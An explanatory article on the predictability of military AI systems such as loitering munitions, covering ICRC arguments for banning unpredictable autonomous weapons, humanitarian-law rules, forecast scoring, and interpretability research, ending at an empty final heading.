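# Predicting how military AI systems will behave, as a part of human control

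## What it means to predict a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence both in weapons and in software that advises people. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. A decision-support system recommends, ranks or summarises, for example by proposing targets, and a person then decides. With either, people hand over part of a task but still answer for the result, so they need to know beforehand, at least roughly, what the system will do. Predictability is how well a given person can say in advance what a system will do, and with what effects, in stated conditions. States have discussed it in Geneva at the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which works under a treaty on conventional weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross told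 the group in a working paper, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), that humans must keep control over weapons and the use of force, both to comply with the law and to satisfy ethical concerns.

A loitering munition is a convenient test case. It is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that hovers over an area, detects a target with its sensors and explodes into it. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of 24 models, found that manufacturers advertise most of them as needing an operator's approval for each strike, with a datalink through which the operator can call the strike off. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), hunts air-defence radars. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025), by contrast, describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", meaning that nobody has to guide it after launch. Many analysts consider it an existing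 autonomous weapon system, though Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode.

Suppose a crew launches a munition of this kind to search a stretch of enemy-held countryside for radar vehicles. Before launch, the operator can predict where the aircraft will fly, how long its fuel will last, which types of radar emission its seeker will home on, and how large the explosion will be. But the operator cannot predict whether any radar in the area will be switched on, which one the seeker will pick up first, when and where it will attack, or whether the vehicle will by then have parked beside a farmhouse. IAI advertises that crews can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location, so operators can face these unknowns even when the munition works as designed. Bode and Watts conclude that sensor-based targeting, on mobile platforms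 that fly further and stay up longer, appears to have made it less predictable where, when and against whom force is used.

A weapon's sensors affect how much its operator has to predict. The Harpy's seeker responds only to things that transmit. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller relative that adds a daylight and infrared camera, so it can also strike targets that emit nothing. The company advertises automatic engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". The operator therefore has to predict how the weapon will classify anything with a shape or a heat signature, which includes far more objects than those with a radar.

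### Output, action and effect

A forecast about the munition may concern its output, its action or its effect. The output is what the software produces from the sensor data, in this case whether a signal matches a radar on the target list. The action is what the munition then does, either diving or continuing to circle. The effect is what happens to the radar, its crew and anyone else nearby. An operator may be almost certain of the output and have no idea what the effect will be, because the seeker can identify the radar correctly while a school bus is passing it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) gives a similar case of a system that capably and reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but never takes account of whether civilians are nearby.

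With decision-support systems, a person stands between the output and its effect. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) describe software that automatically classifies contacts as friendly or hostile. The software does not fire weapons, but people further down the chain may use force because of its classifications. Predicting its effect therefore also requires predicting how its users will behave. Prediction is harder for large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests such models on military decisions, uses the term "predictability problem" to mean the difficulty people have in anticipating a deployed system's behaviour even when it works as designed.

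Who makes the prediction matters as much as what is predicted. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the process leading to an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the strike itself, with different people deciding at each stage. They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which people exercise as it arises. Prior control gives people time to think, but the further ahead of the event they decide, the less accurate their information about the context is.

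For the radar-hunting munition, this divides knowledge awkwardly among the people involved. The designer, perhaps years ahead, knows how the seeker processes a signal but nothing about the valley where someone will use it. A tester knows how it performed on the trial ranges. The commander who plans the mission knows the terrain, the latest intelligence and where the villages are, but probably knows the software only from a manual and a course. The operator has the most recent information, minutes before launch, and with a fire-and-forget weapon that forecast is the last one anybody can act on. With a datalink and an abort command, the operator can still revise the forecast while the munition is in the air. Van Diggelen and colleagues observe that people who work with a system for a long time become better at predicting how it will respond.

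A claim that a system is "predictable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting what, when and under what conditions. The conditions are both environmental (weather, terrain, clutter, civilians, enemy actions) and informational (the sensor feeds, maps, messages and prompts that reach the system and its operator, with their gaps and errors). *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the same point about AI in general, where "predictable" may refer to anything from one system's answer to one query to the direction of the whole field several years out.

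### Predicting and understanding

The standard reference on the subject in the UN debate is Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It starts from the requirement that an AI system should behave as people expect (predictability) and that the reasons behind its behaviour should be "intelligible" (understandability). UNIDIR published the study during a session of the UN expert group. Its press release, *Mystery Machines* (2020), explains that the study was motivated by "significant ambiguity" about these two qualities, which delegates were treating as central. It was unclear what either meant, what part each played in complying with existing law, and how anyone could measure or enforce a suitable level of it.

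Predictability has more than one sense. When UNIDIR (2021) announced a discussion with Holland Michel for the expert group's delegates, it asked what the word means "in a technical and operational sense". A system is technically predictable if it performs in use as it did on the data and in the trials that shaped it. It is operationally predictable if someone can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission. The radar-hunting munition can be highly predictable in the technical sense, because it homes every time on the emissions in its library, but hard to predict in the operational sense, because nobody knows which emissions it will encounter. Many definitions mix the two senses. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) presents a glossary compiled from the concerns of experts in engineering, medicine, aerospace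 and defence. Its entry on predictability ties the term to the question "what will the system do?" and explains it both as accuracy relative to training data and as whether people can anticipate the behaviour.

Understanding means knowing how and why a system produces its behaviour, at the level its user needs. A system that can't be understood in this way is usually called a black box, which Holland Michel describes as a system whose inputs and outputs we know but whose process between them we can't see. How opaque a system is depends partly on who is looking at it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adopts a definition of opacity as the degree of unknown elements in a machine, and draws on the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who counts the user's technical illiteracy as one form of opacity. For example, the engineer who wrote a seeker's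 code may understand it even if the crew does not.

Explainability is related, but it is a property of the machine, namely its capacity to give reasons for its outputs that people can understand. It does not guarantee understanding. Wood cites research in which models that supply explanations are as opaque in practice as models that supply none, and adds that an explanation helps only users who already trust both it and the system. Diplomatic papers tend to group all of these terms under "transparency". *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a report on how states approach transparency, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of it, so two governments can both endorse "transparency" and want different things from a manufacturer.

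Prediction and understanding are worth distinguishing because a person can have either without the other, though they often coincide. A guided torpedo, for example, follows instructions that humans wrote in advance, and van Diggelen and colleagues note that systems of this type typically behave deterministically. A trained crew knows both what the torpedo will do and why.

A trained dog is a familiar example of something people can predict without understanding it. Wood bases an account of military AI on this comparison, and calls soldiers "handlers" rather than users. Armies have relied on animals for centuries without knowing how their minds work, and owners often trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows far more about why it behaves as it does. Trusting an animal is not the same as predicting it, however, which slightly weakens the comparison, and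 Wood concedes in a footnote that owners do not always predict their pets well and that some technical knowledge is necessary. For the machine equivalent, Wood uses a thought experiment about an opaque military system that passes every test across a great many conditions. Wood also holds that nobody can ever have complete confidence in how an opaque system will behave in a particular deployment.

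Conversely, a system can be understood but unpredictable, even if it uses no AI. Everyone knows how a die works, but nobody can predict the next throw. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the acoustic signature of a certain ship. An engineer might know every line of its program and still be unable to say when it will explode or what else will be nearby. The same engineer can easily say what the mine will do if that ship passes directly overhead, because the question now includes the condition that triggers it. The radar-hunting munition is largely similar, in that its behaviour is easy to predict given the radar but hard to predict given only the map.

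Large language models in an advisory role can be both unpredictable and hard to explain. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) states that such models can produce unexpected or incorrect outputs without warning, and that it can be functionally impossible to trace how an input leads to an output through millions of interwoven parameters. A staff officer who asks one about an unfamiliar crisis may be unable to predict its recommendation beforehand or explain it afterwards.

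Reliability is how consistently a system performs its task as intended. Doyle and colleagues distinguish it from predictability because a system can fail predictably. If a seeker never detects one older type of radar, its operator can predict with certainty that it will fail against that radar. A munition that succeeds in 95 launches out of 100 is reliable, but if the five failures follow no pattern that anyone can find, nobody can predict which launch will go wrong or how. Holland Michel considers this typical of autonomous systems, whose failure modes he called "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" when UNIDIR released his later report on data. A reliable system is also not necessarily a desirable one. Wood points out that a weapon may strike less reliably because its designers built in restraint where civilians are at risk.

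### Scoring a forecast

Holland Michel recommends developing standard metrics for grading predictability. Asking operators whether they feel able to predict a system would be the easiest method, but there is evidence against relying on it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 online crowdworkers use a program that labels the sentiment of texts, and varied both whether it explained its labels and how much randomness it contained. Explanations changed how predictable people felt the program was, but not how accurately they predicted it. More randomness made their predictions less accurate, but did not make the program feel less predictable. Crowdworkers using a text classifier are very different from a weapons crew, but the study shows that people's sense of how well they can predict a system may not match how well they do, so their predictions need to be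 tested separately.

A direct test is to have the operator state, before each use, a probability for each action the system might take, given what he or she knows of the environment and the information reaching the system, and then to compare those figures with what happens. The usual yardstick is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let *f* be the forecast probability of an event, such as "the munition will attack something on this flight", and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over *N* flights,

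Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% every time scores exactly 0.25, whatever happens. (With more than two possible actions, one adds up the squared differences for all of them on each flight before averaging, and the maximum becomes 2.)

On ten of 20 hypothetical flights, intelligence reports that the enemy radars transmit continuously, and the munition attacks on nine. On the other ten, the radar crews switch on only in short bursts, and the munition attacks on five. Overall, it attacks on 14 of the 20 flights, or 70%.

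| Operator | Forecast, continuous transmission | Forecast, short bursts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated, uses the intelligence | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Well calibrated, ignores the intelligence | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 95% | 0.27 |

The overconfident operator gave a 95% chance of attack on every flight. Each of the 14 flights with an attack adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the total, and each of the six without one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The sum is 5.45, which averages 0.27 over the 20 flights. The operator was right to expect an attack on 70% of the flights, but still scored worse than someone who gave a 50% chance every time, who would have scored 0.25.

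A little algebra shows where the penalty comes from. If an event really happens with frequency *p*, a constant forecast *f* earns on average

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The second term measures the forecaster's miscalibration, as the squared gap between stated confidence and actual frequency. For the overconfident operator it is (0.95 − 0.70)², or about 0.06. The first term, here 0.21, is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfectly calibrated person with the same knowledge. Better information about the weapon's surroundings can reduce this uncertainty without any change to its software. The operator in the top row faces the same munition and the same 20 flights, and gets below 0.21 only by knowing when the radars transmit.

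The score barely registers rare events, which is a serious weakness when the system is a weapon. Suppose that once in 200 flights the munition attacks something that is not a military radar. An operator who believes this impossible and forecasts 0% each time averages 0.005. One who knows the true rate and forecasts 0.5% averages 0.004975. Their scores are almost identical, although the first operator does not know the most important fact about the weapon. The score also counts an error in forecasting an attack on an empty field the same as an equal error in forecasting an attack on a clinic. A good average is evidence that an operator knows how a system ordinarily behaves in the conditions scored, but someone has to assess rare and grave outcomes separately.

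### The legal rules that call for a forecast

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, deals with those grave outcomes. Much of it depends on what an attacker expects before acting, so applying its rules requires some forecast of effects, even where they don't use the word "predict". The main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

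Under the rule of distinction, attackers must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former. They may target an air-defence radar, for example, but not a weather radar that serves only a civilian airport. The Protocol also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those using weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Lawyers disagree about how this applies to black-box AI systems. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), which grew out of a US Cyber Command legal conference, lists ten questions, starting with whether an AI process can count as discriminating if no one can explain its outcome.

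Proportionality prohibits an attack that the attacker may expect to cause incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must therefore forecast two effects, the civilian harm and the military advantage. Knowing that the munition will dive on a radar somewhere in the search area is not enough to forecast either, because the civilian harm depends on where the radar vehicle is at the time.

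The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive. If a munition cannot be recalled, no one can cancel or suspend the attack after launch, so compliance depends mainly on verifying the target and choosing the place and time beforehand.

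Finally, Article 36 of the Protocol requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is the earliest forecast that the law calls for. The reviewer has the manufacturer's data and the test results but does not yet know where, in what season or against whom the weapon will be used.

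## The view that an unpredictable weapon cannot be controlled

Each of these rules assumes that attackers can foresee, at least roughly, what their attacks will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions and helps to prepare new rules of this kind, concludes that users who cannot foresee an autonomous weapon's effects do not control it. It says states should ban such weapons by treaty. On this view, a weapon must be predictable even if a person is formally in command of it. Campaign groups and many states agree with all or much of this.

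### The last human decision

Someone who fires a guided missile at a warship chooses the target and roughly when and where it will be hit, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, a generalised description such as a type of radar signal or the shape and heat of a tank. In its 2019 paper on autonomy and robotics, the ICRC treats this difference as the one that separates autonomous weapons from all others, however simple or sophisticated the technology.

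The last human decision therefore comes before anyone or anything has selected a target, and the people making it can influence the outcome only by predicting what the weapon will do. The crew that launches the radar-hunting munition does not decide to destroy a particular vehicle beside a farmhouse. Its judgement still covers that strike if it foresaw that a radar might be parked near a house and considered the risk acceptable. A crew that had no means of foreseeing this caused the strike without deciding on it.

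The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives a legal version of this view. The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates the weapon, because the law places its duties on people, and after activation no person is making the assessments it requires. It also cites the 1996 treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and some say it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target.

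Before activating the weapon, its users must therefore satisfy themselves that every strike it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers the strike, throughout the whole area and period of operation, and allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. They don't need to know which strikes will occur, but they need to know which are possible. A larger area, a longer flight or a broader target profile makes more strikes possible. If the users can't tell what would trigger a strike, they can't list the possible strikes at all.

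An operator who watches the weapon and can call it off has a second chance to decide. The ICRC says this requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical control. But the usual military uses of autonomy tend to remove these conditions. The advantages that proponents see, as listed by the ICRC (2021), include striking faster than people can, continuing an attack when the enemy has jammed communications, and operating more weapons with fewer people. Speed takes away the time to intervene, jamming takes away the link, and an operator with many weapons to watch has less attention for each.

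Even with all three conditions in place, people supervise machines badly. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how operators come to trust a reliable system too much and stop monitoring it. It also cites the US Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. The system's commander asked afterwards how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The study also reports a formula from research on unarmed robots, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles, plus the number of payloads they carry, plus one safety officer. By that formula, a single munition with one payload needs three people. A swarm of 20 such munitions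 needs 41, and few armed forces would buy a swarm that needed so many people.

Supervision can therefore correct a forecast of the weapon's behavior but can seldom replace one. Users who have neither a forecast nor supervision do not control what the weapon does, even though they can launch it.

This reasoning applies less strongly to decision-support systems, because a person still decides after seeing the output, and the ICRC's 2025 paper leaves them out. But Boulanin and colleagues observe that if people merely rubber-stamp the targets a machine proposes, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon, even though it looks like a remote-controlled one.

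### What the attacker has to foresee

To comply with the principle of distinction, users of an autonomous weapon must foresee everything that could trigger it and the legal status of each at the moment of the strike. How hard this is depends on the target. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, and their status rarely changes during an attack. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. A weapon programmed to strike vehicles of that type could as easily strike one full of fleeing civilians.

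A person's protected status can change in seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look, to a sensor, much like one about to fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still or crawl towards the enemy line to seek medical help. The ICRC concludes that no target profile is likely to capture all the signs that a person is protected, and that whoever activates the weapon can't foresee them either. This is one of its reasons for wanting a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

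The forecast of civilian harm that proportionality requires must also include indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee, such as the consequences of damaging a city's power supply. The military advantage is uncertain as well, because the value of destroying an object may fall sharply within a day. The ICRC discusses a case similar to the radar-hunting munition, in which an army launches loitering weapons at radars. If the strikes are part of a concerted attack on an air-defence system, the army may value each one for its contribution to that attack. If they are not, it has to weigh each strike separately, which means foreseeing the advantage of destroying a radar it has not yet identified.

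The duty to take precautions also requires attackers to gather current information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. The ICRC holds that neither instructions given beforehand nor a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism is enough by itself. If the attacker could feasibly use another weapon that would let a person intervene before the strike, or allow civilians to be warned, the rules may require the attacker to use it.

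Precautions also depend on knowing how the sensors behave. A crew can't use a laser-guided bomb sensibly without knowing that smoke can block the laser. The ICRC says that users of an autonomous weapon likewise need to know how darkness, weather, deception and jamming affect what its sensors measure and what its software does with those measurements.

Using an unpredictable weapon conflicts most directly with the ban on indiscriminate attacks. According to the ICRC, users who cannot anticipate what will trigger a weapon cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects, so activating it is "tantamount to blind firing". For example, an attack on troop carriers would be indiscriminate if the user did not know whether anything else in the area might set off the weapon.

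That rule concerns a particular use. A related rule prohibits some weapons altogether, because nobody can aim them or limit their effects in their normal or expected circumstances of use. The ICRC believes that this rule can cover opaque autonomous weapons, and that it probably covers those whose software goes on learning after activation, since the learning would make an assessment done at launch out of date. For the same reason, it says, a state must repeat its legal review if learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets.

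The treaties do not mention predictability, so this derivation is an interpretation. It is most persuasive for the ban on indiscriminate attacks, because limiting an effect requires some idea of what the effect will be. It is less persuasive as a judgment on whole classes of technology, and the ICRC itself mostly writes that such weapons would "likely" be unlawful. The ICRC also acknowledges that states disagree about which limits existing law already contains, and gives this as a reason for a new treaty.

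### From concern to a proposed ban

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons publicly in 2011, and since 2015 it has urged states to agree on limits. In its early papers, the ICRC treated unpredictability as a risk to manage. In a paper for a UN meeting of experts, it wrote that using a weapon with wholly or partly unpredictable effects would create a significant risk of breaking the law (ICRC, 2016). Reducing that risk might mean limiting or removing the weapon's autonomy.

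The same paper considered who would be held responsible for the result. Unpredictability can make it hard to convict anyone of a war crime, because programmers and operators may not have had the required knowledge or intent. But a court might convict a commander who used the weapon knowing that its effects were unpredictable, if the court found that decision reckless.

The ICRC (2019) used firmer language in a statement to the UN expert group, saying that a weapon "unpredictable by design" would be unlawful by its nature. It included in this class any weapon whose software can set its own goals or change its functioning after deployment. But it admitted that it was hard to say how much predictability the law requires, and asked states for their views.

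The ICRC's technical paper of that year helps to explain why it did not call for a ban on every autonomous weapon. The paper distinguishes predictability in a broad sense, knowing the outcome, from predictability in a narrow sense, knowing how the system works. All autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger them. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data, adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. A ban on every weapon that is unpredictable in the broad sense would cover the guns that navies have used for decades to defend ships against missiles.

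In May 2021 the ICRC called for new binding law. It had previously left open whether limits should be treaty rules, policy standards or shared practice. It recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Users who can predict a weapon's effects can limit them beforehand, and an explanation lets others establish afterwards why it struck a particular person or object, so that they can hold someone to account. The ICRC also recommended banning the use of autonomous weapons to target people, and restricting all remaining autonomous weapons.

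Defense One (2021) quoted the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, as saying that unpredictable weapons should be ruled out "notably because of their indiscriminate effects". It also quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who expected many states to take their cues from the ICRC. Campaigners welcomed the change. *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, by the international coalition Stop Killer Robots, listed a ban on unpredictable systems first among the components of a future treaty. The coalition added that states had adopted no weapons treaty in recent decades without the ICRC's active engagement. The British advocacy group Article 36, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, attached as much importance to the structure of prohibitions and regulations as to the call for new law.

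Support among states is broad but less specific. In October 2022, a group of 70 states told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that human beings must exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement when using weapons. A government can endorse that statement without accepting a ban on any particular system. The ICRC says states recognise a need for sufficient predictability, both to comply with the law and for practical military reasons.

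The 2025 paper, published in October and reissued with revisions in December, keeps the 2021 recommendations and gives the detailed legal argument for them. The ICRC now asks that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and names machine learning and certain swarms as likely to fail this test. It argues that the behaviour of a complex swarm can be forecast only as a probability distribution, and finds it difficult to accept that a commander could direct or limit a weapon on that basis. This part of the argument is weak, because forecasts about ordinary weapons are probabilistic too. The important factors are the width of the distribution and the severity of its worst outcomes, and the ICRC sets no threshold for either. In August 2026 the ICRC urged the expert group to adopt its draft elements as a basis for treaty negotiations.

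### From unpredictability to limits on use

A commander can make a weapon's effects easier to foresee without altering its software. Boulanin and colleagues explain how, drawing on a 2019 workshop in Stockholm where experts discussed fictional but realistic missions on land, at sea and in the air. Some participants thought better technology might eventually make most human control during an attack unnecessary, while others thought the law requires human judgement however capable the weapon is. But both groups agreed that controls were needed on the weapon's settings, its surroundings and how people interact with it. The study's general test is that users should have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, and should exercise judgement and intent in each attack.

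Its reason for limiting targets is that users cannot be certain what will trigger the weapon. If the target profile covers only incoming missiles or warships, users can reasonably assume that whatever matches it will be a lawful target. If the profile covers a common type of vehicle, they can assume this only where they have reliably kept civilian vehicles out.

Uncertainty about where the weapon will strike is a reason to limit the area in which it operates. A smaller area is easier to survey beforehand and to watch during the attack. Users can also choose a place without civilians, or create one with fences, warnings, or exclusion zones for ships and aircraft. According to the study, this is difficult in populated areas, and an adversary may interfere.

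The limit on time arises because a forecast goes out of date. Suppose a target is clear of civilians at launch, and each hour there is an independent 2% chance that some move in beside it. The chance that this has happened is 11% after six hours and 38% after a day. The users' forecast therefore becomes less reliable over time, even though the weapon's behaviour does not change.

Supervision deals with the changes that remain possible. According to the study, it is necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings, though some weapons aimed only at objects might do without it in narrow circumstances. The measures can partly make up for one another. If the enemy is likely to jam the link, for example, users should set tighter limits on targets and include a mechanism that shuts the weapon down. In most foreseeable cases, however, users will probably need every kind of control,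 according to the study.

Boulanin and colleagues say throughout that these measures "reduce or compensate for" unpredictability. Shortening a flight reduces unpredictability because fewer outcomes remain possible. Clearing civilians from an area compensates for it, because a wrong prediction about which object the weapon will hit does less harm, even though the prediction is no easier to make. The ICRC treats limits mainly as a requirement for prediction, arguing that users can assess every possible strike only if strict constraints keep the number of outcomes small.

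### Artillery, mines and soldiers

Critics can reply that war has always been unpredictable. Shells scatter, mines explode under whoever steps on them, and soldiers panic or disobey. If the law tolerates all this, it seems arbitrary to demand more of a machine. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, raised the underlying question during the UN discussions in April 2016. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Wallach, 2016) proposed to define predictability and risk to help clarify whether autonomous weapons are inherently more hazardous than existing ones.

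Gunners can't say exactly where an artillery shell will land, but they choose the aim point and the moment of firing, and they know roughly how far shells scatter. Boulanin and colleagues accept that the "fog of war" affects every weapon, but they distinguish ordinary weapons because their users choose the specific target, time and place. This distinction has limits, since gunners firing at a map reference in the dark may know less about who is there than a ship's crew knows about the missiles its automatic guns will engage over open sea. But the ban on indiscriminate attacks applies to the gunners too.

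Mines support the ICRC's case more than they undermine it. A pressure mine is mechanically about as predictable as a weapon can be, but its user can't foresee who will step on it or when. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and points to how states responded to them. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Treaty rules of 1980 and 1996 restricted landmines and came to require fencing, monitoring and limits on how long they stay active. Most states judged these rules insufficient for mines that people set off, and in 1997 they agreed to ban those mines. But that treaty did not ban anti-vehicle mines, so the precedent supports restricting some unpredictable weapons as well as prohibiting others.

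Soldiers are also hard to predict. A commander who sends out a patrol doesn't know whom it will shoot or exactly how frightened 20-year-olds will behave. But each soldier is legally required to judge the target again before firing, and can notice a raised hand or hold fire out of mercy. A human therefore makes the last decision at the moment of the shot. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision comes at launch, and the soldier's legal duties do not pass to the machine.

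Proponents of autonomous weapons sometimes argue that the machines will comply with the law better than people do. The ICRC answers that humans are using weapons in both cases, so the proper comparison is between humans who choose their targets and humans who don't. It maintains that autonomy worsens every existing difficulty in foreseeing and limiting a weapon's effects. It offers no measurements for this, and in some settings, such as defending a ship against missiles, a machine may well make fewer mistakes. But the claim that a weapon will make fewer unlawful strikes than soldiers would is a forecast of how it will behave in given conditions. The claim can justify using the weapon only if that behavior can be predicted reliably.

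### Predictable and still unlawful

A weapon that fires at everything warm and moving is easy to predict, but nobody could lawfully use it in a town. The same is true of a weapon that never recognises surrender. The ICRC notes that using such weapons against people on a large scale could breach the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors. Since even a perfectly predictable weapon can be unlawful to use, predictability may seem to be the wrong thing to regulate.

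The ICRC answers that predictability is necessary but not sufficient. It separately proposes a ban on targeting people, and it would restrict even sufficiently predictable weapons, because their users still can't know every detail of the attack. Predictability matters because it lets people apply the other rules in time. A commander who knows beforehand that a weapon will strike ambulances can refuse to use it where there are any, instead of finding out after the attack.

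The reverse case is more awkward for the ICRC. Suppose users release an opaque weapon over a stretch of sea where everything it could possibly hit is an enemy warship. They can't say which ship it will attack or why it would select that one, but every strike in *S* is lawful. They have foreseen enough by the standard of assessing all possible strikes, but they may not have foreseen enough under the wording of the proposed ban, which also requires them to understand and explain the weapon's effects.

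## The view that prediction depends on understanding

A crew using a weapon on land can seldom judge in advance everything it might hit, unlike a crew using one over a sea that holds only enemy warships. The crew on land has to predict how the weapon will respond to things that never came up in training or tests. The campaign groups Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots hold that this requires understanding what makes the weapon fire. They make prediction depend on understanding, whereas the ICRC's proposed ban lists the two side by side. The best argument for the campaigners' position starts from the limits of a good record.

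### What a good record leaves open

A classifier that sorts photographs into tanks and trucks might be trained and tested only on pictures in which every tank stands in front of trees and every truck stands on an open road. It could learn to recognise either the tanks or the trees. Its record on these pictures would be perfect either way, but if it had learned to recognise trees, it would label a truck parked in a wood as a tank.

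More tests of the same sort can't settle which rule the software learned. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the odds after testing:

P(trees | record) / P(tanks | record) = [P(trees) / P(tanks)] × [P(record | trees) / P(record | tanks)]

Either rule would certainly have produced this record, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A tester who thought the two rules equally likely before the first picture should still think so after ten thousand. The record does rule out a classifier that guesses at random, but the tester can't use it to predict what will happen to the farmer's truck. Knowing that the software responds to trees would be enough to predict that.

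AI researchers have long told a story about a network that distinguished friendly tanks from enemy ones by whether the sky was overcast. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), which combines many proposals for human control over weapons, repeats it as a warning to commanders. The story may be apocryphal, but real networks can have the same fault. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and they identified the right type 99.1% of the time. Networks trained and tested on the same images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground, were still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

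That result proves that the ground reveals the answer, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Better evidence comes from a newer set of images of 40 civilian vehicle types in several kinds of terrain. Networks trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8% on fresh images from those scenes and 22.8% on images from a factory, a city and woodland. When Shaya hid the background in training and testing, the score in the new places rose to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the networks. That is still a very poor score, and someone who knew only about the background problem would have expected the fix to help far more than it did.

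Shaya also tested a network already pre-trained on radar images. It matched the other network's 99.1% on MSTAR, but with the vehicle removed it scored 79.2%, about six points more than the other. Shaya concludes that this network relies more on the background, which nobody could have told from the 99.1% score.

### Reading a rule from the inside

If knowing how a system works lets people predict what it will do in new conditions, researchers should be able to demonstrate this. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small neural networks to judge strings of brackets. A network could judge every training example correctly either by checking that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets nested properly. The two rules give different answers for a string such as "))((", which has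 equal numbers in the wrong order, and the training data contained no strings like that.

All 270 networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings of the new type, some counted, some checked nesting, and a few used only the first bracket, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. The researchers then examined the networks' "attention", which determines how much each part of the input contributes, while the networks processed familiar strings only. Networks whose attention tracked the nesting usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. The researchers could therefore use internal evidence to distinguish networks that had almost identical scores on familiar strings.

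When Li and colleagues disabled these attention patterns, they found that one type supported the nesting rule, as they expected. Another type predicted use of the rule just as well, but networks followed the rule better without it. The forecast was therefore right even though the obvious explanation, that these patterns helped networks follow the rule, was wrong for the second type. By contrast, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that the best predictors of a language model's correctness on unfamiliar inputs were internal features that cause its behaviour.

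It is therefore unclear how much understanding prediction requires. A reliable warning sign may be enough, just as a sailor can use a barometer without knowing any physics. But Li and colleagues learned which signs to trust by comparing hundreds of networks on toy problems, and an army won't have hundreds of versions of a targeting system to compare. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting such failures beforehand as a significant challenge for current methods.

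### What a user has to know

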